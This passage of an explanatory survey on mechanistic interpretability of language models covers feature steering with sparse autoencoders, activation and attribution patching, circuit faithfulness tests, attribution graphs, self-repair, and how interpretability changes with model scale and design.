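Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its residual stream as it runs. To hold feature $i$ at a chosen value $\alpha$, they compute:

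$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,v_i$$

Researchers can hold one feature at a chosen value while leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

A steering direction can also be found by subtraction. To make a model answer in French, a researcher can average its activations on French text and subtract the average for other languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of this kind on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, scored on whether the answer was relevant and in the right language. Subtraction scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be due entirely to the SAE.

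On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark used poorly chosen features with unreliable labels. They matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites' topics, SAEs then performed about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

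Asking the model to mention the topic still worked better than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that prompting is hard to beat, because developers train models to follow prompts, and they call steering a form of controlled damage. Their improvement also required thousands of labelled posts, although much of the original method's appeal is that it needs no labels.

Steering a model by turning up a feature can harm its recall of facts. Goodfire's engineers asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model spoke like a pirate and got most facts right. At 1, it got many facts wrong and gave some distances and speeds in nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the language model that graded the answers still gave a high score. Goodfire does not know why steering harms recall.

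The best dictionary for steering may be a poor one for detection. In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with smaller, sparser dictionaries near the middle of the model, while detection tends to benefit from larger ones nearer the start or end.

### The state of SAEs in 2026

It is hard to tell whether newer SAEs are improving, because the standard tests are noisy. Chanin examined SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests. Two of its metrics measure whether removing the features linked to a concept reduces the accuracy of only the relevant classifiers. At some settings, scores on these metrics fell as an SAE trained longer, as though an untrained one were better.

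Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each, with different random starting points. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different design scored best in each round of training. Small improvements that developers report from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, even as it released its largest set of them. Other developers have continued to train SAEs. By late 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, along with a set from Alibaba called Qwen Scope. Its users could search more than 50 million features and other directions.

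The best reason to use learned features is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a researcher training a probe has to choose the concept beforehand. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so it seemed to represent errors in code generally. When they increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set the activation to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced.

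An SAE, once trained, can also be used for many questions. One or a few prompts are often enough to find a relevant feature, whereas each new probe may need its own dataset. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues also made directions by subtraction, using the same few examples they had used to find features. Most of these directions failed to steer the model as intended, even where the features succeeded. This is consistent with SAEs' poor benchmark results, because the simple methods had plenty of labelled data in those tests. An SAE has the advantage mainly when examples are scarce or the concept is unknown.

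Templeton and colleagues also found that randomly sampled features were easier to interpret than randomly sampled neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so most of these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. But the comparison with neurons dates from 2024, before researchers began to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

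Goodfire used its SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking to turn features up or down while the trillion-parameter model was still reasoning. It notes that a prompt generally changes a model's answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. Goodfire published examples, but no success rate or comparison with simpler directions. The examples show that feature steering is possible in a model of this size, but not that an SAE is the best way to do it.

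## Testing which parts cause an answer

Turning up a feature can change a model's answer even if that feature played no part in the original answer. To find out which parts produced an answer, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and swap activations between the runs.

The prompt "The parents near the car" should be followed by "are", and "The parent near the car" by "is". Suppose a model scores "are" 3 points above "is" on the plural prompt and 2 points below it on the singular one. A researcher runs the model on the singular prompt and saves one attention head's output at "car". They then run the plural prompt, replace the head's output at "car" with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual. If "are" now leads by only 1 point instead of 3, the head was carrying much of the information that the subject is plural.

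This technique is activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a part $n$ in a way that simplifies to:

$$I(n) = m\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt under study, $x'$ is the other prompt, and $n(x')$ is the part's activation on $x'$. The metric $m$ measures the behaviour, in this case the lead of "are". The head's effect is 1 − 3 = −2.

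Patching uses an activation that the model produces itself, unlike setting a head's output to zero, and it tests for one piece of information. A head that only signals that a verb comes next has the same output for both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. Researchers also run the test in reverse, inserting the plural activation into the singular prompt. This shows whether the head's signal is enough to produce the plural verb, rather than whether the model needs it.

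### The cost of testing parts one at a time

Each patch needs its own run of the model. The times below assume ten runs a second:

| What the researcher patches | Runs per prompt pair | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each head of OPT-66B | 4,608 | 8 minutes |
| Each neuron of OPT-66B, at all positions together | 2.4 million | 2.7 days |
| Every pair of heads in OPT-66B | 10.6 million | 12 days |
| Each neuron of Chinchilla 70B at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 8.6 years |

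The last count comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which developed Chinchilla. One prompt pair is seldom enough, since a head may respond to something specific to parents or cars, and testing a hundred pairs would take a hundred times as long. Testing heads one at a time is practical even in a large model, but testing every neuron at every position is not.

### Estimating every effect at once

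Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. The researcher multiplies it by the difference between the two prompts:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}$$

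If a neuron's activation is 4 on the plural prompt and −1 on the singular one, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is −5 × 0.3 = −1.5. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every part. The researcher then patches the highest-ranked parts individually, which reveals any whose effects were overestimated. Parts wrongly ranked low are a bigger problem, because nobody tests them.

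Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why this happens. One is that the softmax in an attention head can be nearly flat. If one position scores 6 and the only other position scores 0, the first gets a weight of 99.8%, and small changes to its score hardly affect that weight. If patching lowers the score to −1, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by less than 2 percentage points, but it falls by 73. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps corrects this error, and takes less compute than two extra runs.

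Attribution patching can also miss an important part when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 1 point to a score but also causes later parts to subtract 0.8, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the subtraction by a quarter, the estimated effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time. They also patch random groups of the low-ranked parts to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important parts with less computation than the other fast methods they tried, and their corrections improved it further.

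Errors can also build up further along. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. In GPT-2 Small, they found a head with the seventh-largest true effect that attribution patching ranked 27th. Their correction adds a term for how the gradient itself changes along the way:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{I} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = n(x') - n(x)$$

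The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the metric, but the researcher needs only its product with $\delta$, which takes one more backward pass. The correction moved the head up to 12th. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five most important parts as a share of the range of true effects. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error from 20% to 4% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. The factual prompts replaced one word with a random one, which may have changed the activations too much for any estimate of this kind. Even so, someone investigating a factual error, such as a wrong capital, should patch many candidates individually. The largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters.

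Scoring parts one at a time can also miss parts that work together. The names task is a standard test, with prompts such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the answer is "Jessica". In GPT-2 Small, several heads jointly stop the model from repeating "Michael". In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that a gradient method took 4 seconds to find a circuit but dropped some of these heads. A slower method, which learns which connections to cut, took 2,921 seconds. When they used the gradient only to discard the least promising connections and ran the slower method on the rest, the whole search took 1,579 seconds and kept the heads. This is still slow for a model with 144 heads and a task that researchers already understood.

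### Testing a whole circuit

Once researchers have a list of parts, they need to check that it explains the behaviour. Arora and colleagues use two scores, averaged over test prompts:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the metric for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric when every part under study is held at its average activation. $m(C)$ is the metric when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\overline{C})$ is the metric when everything except the circuit does. Suppose the lead of "are" is 3 in the whole model, 0.2 with every part at its average, 2.9 with only the circuit working and 0.3 with only the rest working. Faithfulness is then 2.7 / 2.8 = 0.96, and completeness is 0.1 / 2.8 = 0.04. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness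 and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

Faithfulness alone can be misleading. If two heads can each supply the plural, a circuit with only one of them may have a faithfulness close to 1. But when the researcher switches that circuit off, the other head still supplies the plural, so completeness will also be close to 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a part.

The verb-agreement circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores. Arora and colleagues found it with RelP, a variant of attribution patching that uses a simplified copy of the model for the backward pass. In the copy, the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream stay fixed at their values for the current prompt, and Swish becomes multiplication by a fixed number. Where the model multiplies two quantities together, as in a gated neuron, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting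 the result twice.

RelP needs one backward pass. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, took ten in this study. RelP also produced better circuits at the same size. RelP's simplification affects only which neurons are chosen, because Arora and colleagues tested the circuits in the original model.

The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence patterns. They also tried choosing neurons without a second prompt, by comparing each activation with zero. The circuits were still good, which is useful because real questions seldom come with a matching second prompt.

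In these tests, only neurons counted as parts and the attention heads kept working normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. When Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them instead, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

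### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the parts of a model that produce an answer influence each other. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, demonstrated the method on an 18-layer language model. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, so the graph consists of learned features rather than neurons. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, they also froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for the prompt. With these fixed, each feature affects later ones in direct proportion to its activation. For instance, a feature with activation 2 adds 0.8 to the input of a later feature if the connection between them has strength 0.4.

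The graph also includes the input tokens, the output scores, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page describes an open-source version that can also set features to chosen values, so researchers can check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model works out the state first. Arora and colleagues traced the same question through the neurons of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups similar to Anthropic's. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the group for the general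 concept of a state did not alter the top answer, so a sensible label did not guarantee that a group had much influence.

The graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an independent summary of Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The attention patterns are frozen, so if a model answers wrongly because a head attended to the wrong word, the graph can show what the head copied but not why it attended there. QK attribution was a later attempt to explain why heads attend where they do. Knowledge Atlas adds that the graphs are hard to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output.

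Cutting a graph down to a readable size also loses part of the behaviour. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) kept the 200 most important feature activations for each prompt in the names task. Average faithfulness was 0.43 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.55 in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The standard deviation in the Gemma model was 0.46, so a graph might be nearly complete for one prompt and almost useless for another. Some features mattered mainly in combination, like the cooperating heads in GPT-2 Small. Checking how features interacted raised faithfulness in the Gemma model from 0.29 to 0.34 with 50 activations, but made no difference with 200.

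### When other parts compensate

A part that contributes to an answer may seem unimportant when a researcher removes it, because later parts change what they do. This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the right answer's score with the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

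If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it recalled facts. When they removed a layer from the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that contributed 2 points would therefore seem to contribute only 0.6. Some researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, causes this compensation, but this model was trained without it.

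The best-known example of backup heads comes from the names task. In GPT-2 Small, three heads normally copy the right name to the output, and eight known backup heads do more of this work when those three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads by their effect on the answer and scores how well the ranking picks out the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is 0.60 with the three main heads present and rises to 0.94 when they are removed. In OPT-66B, repeating the single-head test after removing the main heads would take about 4,600 more runs, while testing every pair of heads would take 10.6 million.

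Some self-repair happens without backups. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the model then scales up what remains, including support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they caution that the figure isn't precise. Setting a head's output to zero can change the stream's length so much that the right answer's score rises, even if the head supported that answer. Replacing the output with a patched or average value generally causes less distortion.

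In other cases, a later part was already offsetting some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other part has replaced the head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the names task to two heads of this kind, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier layers already predict.

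*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that researchers have mistaken much of this standing opposition for repair. In the names task, all seven heads that fitted its account were already pushing against the answer in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both opposition and repair in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the opposition almost disappeared and the backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backup heads must also have been responding to something else.

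When one part of a model is removed, other parts can partly compensate. Because of this self-repair, a small effect is weak evidence that the removed part was idle. Self-repair also complicates the importance scores that engineers use for pruning. Rushing and Nanda found it in several model families, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes overcorrected. They think circuit searches can usually still work, because a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they can be detected despite self-repair. Parts near the cut-off are easier to include or leave out by mistake.

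### Chinchilla and the multiple-choice letters

Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. The paper studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from school biology to professional accounting.

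The smaller Chinchilla models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, chose the right letter about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, while the largest chose it 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its letter. Only the largest model could do even a simplified version of the task that asked which option matched a given word. Researchers therefore could not have studied this ability in the smaller models.

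Lieberum and colleagues measured each part's direct contribution to the correct letter by multiplying its output at the last token by the unembedding, which avoided a separate run for every part. They averaged the results over 128 questions from six topics that the model handled well. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. The researchers then copied the activations of all 45 parts from one question into another with a different correct letter. The model mostly gave the first question's correct letter, and its accuracy was close to normal.

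The attention patterns suggested how the model formed its answer. A few "content gatherer" heads attended to the text of the correct option and brought information about it to the last token. "Correct letter" heads used that information to attend to the matching label, A, B, C or D, and copied the letter to the output. Other heads always attended mostly to the same letter, or spread their attention evenly over all four. The researchers did not verify every step in this process.

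Some measurements were also hard to explain. The two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually, and almost all 45 parts seemed to make the answer worse when B was correct. The researchers suspected that backup behaviour was distorting these results, but did not test this.

They then tried to work out what information the correct-letter heads used to find the right label. Each head's queries and keys have 128 numbers, but the researchers could reduce them to three each without hurting the heads' performance on the task. In this smaller space, the keys for the four labels formed separate clusters, and the queries pointed towards the cluster of the right answer. The researchers guessed that the three numbers encoded an item's place in a list. If so, the reduced heads should also work with other labels.

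Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introduction made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The activations for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A, B, C and D but were weaker. With the numbers 1 to 4, the whole model did poorly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads evidently represented position in a list to some extent but also depended on the familiar letters.

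Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, with variables for the item numbers and the identity of each label. The program describes the heads well on ordinary questions, but the researchers warn that it leaves out details likely to matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

Finding the parts that cause an answer worked on a model with 5,120 attention heads because the calculation is the same as for 144 heads and only takes longer. More computation does not produce a description of what those parts do that holds for new inputs, because someone has to propose the description and think of cases where it might fail. Researchers still had this difficulty in 2026 with the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

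## Measuring whether larger models are harder to read

Many researchers assume that large models are harder to interpret than small ones. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives several reasons to expect this in models with 70 billion parameters or more. These models have more interacting components, and each output token may depend on more heads in more layers, so researchers would have more parts to explain. Larger models may also rely more on superposition, which would make each part harder to interpret, but the survey presents this only as a hypothesis.

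Testing the assumption that larger models are harder to read requires applying the same measure to models of different sizes. Researchers have done this for neurons, circuits and unusually large activations. The largest language model in these comparisons has 35 billion parameters, about an eightieth of Kimi K3's total.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

In November 2026, inneratom-ai published the widest comparison of neurons so far. It covers 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test comes from Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, who switched off the weaker neurons in one model and saw its loss rise by 2.9%. For each model, inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons needed on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

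In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so it needed far more of them:

$$\text{270 million parameters: } 0.379 \times 37{,}000 \approx 14{,}000 \text{ neurons per token}$$

$$\text{27 billion parameters: } 0.215 \times 1{,}330{,}000 \approx 286{,}000 \text{ neurons per token}$$

The share also fell with size in the other three dense families, while the number rose. Because the families cover different size ranges, the last column gives the average rise per doubling of parameters, using the models' nominal sizes.

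| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

Someone explaining a prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model could ignore almost four fifths of its neurons, but would still have twenty times as many left as in the smallest. These figures measure how many neurons there are to explain, but not whether each one is harder to understand.

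The test may also be slightly stricter for larger models. They predict text better, so their loss starts lower and a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, the test allows an increase of 0.087 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one. This difference could account for some of the growth in the number of neurons.

If the Gemma 3 trend continued, a dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 3 million neurons per token. That is a long extrapolation, and there is much less evidence for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3. inneratom-ai compared two mixture-of-experts Granite models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The larger one needed more neurons, mostly because it has more layers.

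Comparing a small dense model with a large mixture of experts could be misleading, because the mixture's router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In the two mixtures that inneratom-ai checked, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens. The group counted a neuron as selective if its strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. By that measure, a neuron that responds to the start of a line would look like a digit detector if the router sent its expert only digits.

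inneratom-ai is a little-known group, and this was its first post on the forum LessWrong, where it asked readers to point out mistakes. The agreement between four families is a good sign, but other researchers still need to repeat the measurements.

### Whether each neuron becomes more legible

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that appear in more than one model. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of separately trained models of similar size, such as a Pythia and an OPT model, and calculated how closely the activations of every neuron in one model tracked those of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the other's best match.

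In language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons $R$ grew with the total number of neurons $N$ as

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

The total number of neurons grew 50-fold, from about 40,000 to 2 million. With an exponent of 0.6, that increase gives about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

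Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output direction with every token in the vocabulary and calculated the kurtosis of the resulting scores, the same measure Avrahamy and colleagues used to find neurons with one clear concept. In the Pythia models, average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons but stayed near zero for other neurons. Rosetta neurons in larger models also fired more often on specialised text such as code and mathematics.

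One Rosetta neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript. When the researchers used it to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several languages, it scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Another neuron that also fired on JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by treating a network as having a limited budget for keeping features apart. If $s_r$ is how cleanly a single neuron isolates the $r$-th most important feature, the network solves

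$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\; \sum_r r^{-\beta}\,\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The factor $r^{-\beta}$ gives less important features less weight, and the logarithm gives diminishing returns for improving a feature that is already clean. The budget, $\kappa N$, grows with the number of neurons. In the best solution, the network isolates features down to a cut-off rank that grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the rest mixed together. Values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2 give the observed exponents. But the researchers assume that networks of every size have more features than neurons, so the good fit cannot settle whether large models use superposition.

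The evidence that most neurons in a large model are uninterpretable is weaker. Kurtosis picks out neurons that promote a few particular tokens, but a neuron can have one clear job without doing so. It can also have one clear job without having a counterpart in another model. These results are therefore compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures as proxies, since researchers have no agreed test of whether a neuron has a single meaning.

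*Neurons in Large Language Models*, an older comparison by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, also found that some neurons become easier to read as models grow and others harder. Larger models had more neurons that detect particular tokens and more that never activate. But they represented position less explicitly than smaller models, which had sets of neurons that marked a range of positions in the text.

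### Vision models of different sizes

The largest test with human participants used vision models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Neither model size nor training dataset size affected how interpretable the units were. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the latest ones seemed harder.

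Cammarata improved and retrained InceptionV1, a network also called GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the design to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were, although the model's size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them "broadly legible at every scale". The smaller versions had coarser concepts. For example, a single neuron in a smaller version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds.

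The results do not directly conflict, because the human study compared existing models that differed in many ways, while Cammarata varied the size of one design. In both cases, legibility depended more on design than on size. However, the evidence for Cammarata's models is an informal assessment by the person who trained them, and language models may not behave the same way. Cammarata reports similar results for language models as large as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues. The sparsity figures in that paper all come from one 35-billion-parameter model.

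### Circuits for the same task

Individual neurons could stay easy to interpret while the circuits connecting them grow. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks: the names task, verb agreement, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and completing a year so that a war ends after it begins. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

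In the names task, models from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same algorithm. Some heads detected that a name was repeated, others used this to direct attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copied the remaining name or suppressed the repeated one. The smallest of these models had no separate heads for detecting duplicate tokens, but its circuit was otherwise similar.

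The algorithm also stayed stable as training continued, even when individual heads changed roles. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task.

Larger models used larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit was 0.6 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for both the name and verb-agreement tasks, and 0.9 for the year task. These correlations come from only a few model sizes, and circuit sizes also fluctuated during training. The researchers left out the two largest Pythia models because finding their circuits would have taken too much computation. They also warn that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow more varied algorithms. For example, the smaller Chinchilla models could not do multiple-choice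 questions.

A model's attention design may matter more than its size. In ordinary attention, every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, which is now common because it saves memory, several heads share them. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to do 80% damage to each task.

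| Model | Names | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | Cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Neither family shows a consistent trend with size, but the two families differ greatly. Venkatesh concludes that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than researchers assume. Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison can't prove the attention design is responsible, because the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The number of heads for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model is also uncertain, because the paper gives both one and eight.

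Treating these counts as circuit sizes has another problem. In the two larger Qwen models, the head that mattered most for names and for factual recall was in the first layer. The model may need a head there to process almost any text, in which case removing it would break many behaviours without showing how any of them work. The counts measure how easily a behaviour breaks, but not whether the removed heads would be enough to produce it on their own.

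### Very large activations

In most large language models, a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. A common definition of these massive activations is values above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found them in 20 of 24 recent models.

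Very large activations can distort other measurements. In one token's residual stream in Qwen3-8B, the largest value was 17,664 and the median was about 3. If the other 4,095 values were all about 3, the vector they form would have a length of about 200. Two tokens with the same huge value in the same position would therefore look almost identical by cosine similarity, whatever the other values represented. Large values also cause a problem when engineers store activations in 8 bits, because a scale that reaches 17,664 has steps of about 139, and a value of 3 rounds to zero.

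The largest activation usually grew with model size within a family. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 7,968 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 30,848 in the 32-billion-parameter one, but in Gemma 2 it was lower in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one. The differences between families were much larger. Among models with roughly 30 billion parameters, the largest activation was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 696,320 in the largest Gemma 3.

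Mixtures of experts had lower peaks than dense models of similar total size, by a factor of 23 in Qwen3 and 14 in Qwen3.5. There are only two pairs to compare, so some other difference in training could be responsible. Training also affected the peak, which rose by about a third in one model, Ling-mini, between 5 trillion and 20 trillion training tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such outliers depend on pretraining conditions and are not an inevitable result of size.

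Researchers now understand fairly well how these values arise. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add the huge values to the stream, where they remain through the middle layers until a few late layers cancel them by adding almost exactly the opposite values. They come mainly from gated neurons whose gate and "up" weights point in nearly the same direction. The activation of such a neuron grows roughly with the square of the input along that direction, so an input ten times as strong produces an activation about a hundred times as large.

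The model rescales the stream before each layer reads it. After rescaling, a token with massive activations looks almost the same whatever the text is, so the model can use it as a constant. One use is to create attention sinks, the tokens that heads place weight on when there is nothing useful to fetch. Sun and colleagues could suppress either the massive activations or the sinks by changing the model's design, without making it worse at predicting text. An enormous activation therefore does not necessarily represent an important concept. Deleting one from a finished model can still do damage, because the model has learned to rely on it.

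### Training models to have simpler circuits

Because design and training affect legibility so much, some researchers try to train models that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

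They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when everything outside it was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit closes a string with the matching single or double quotation mark, and needs only nine connections. In this circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

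A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers understood it well enough to predict that a longer list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly, which it did. Longer lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, and each took about a day.

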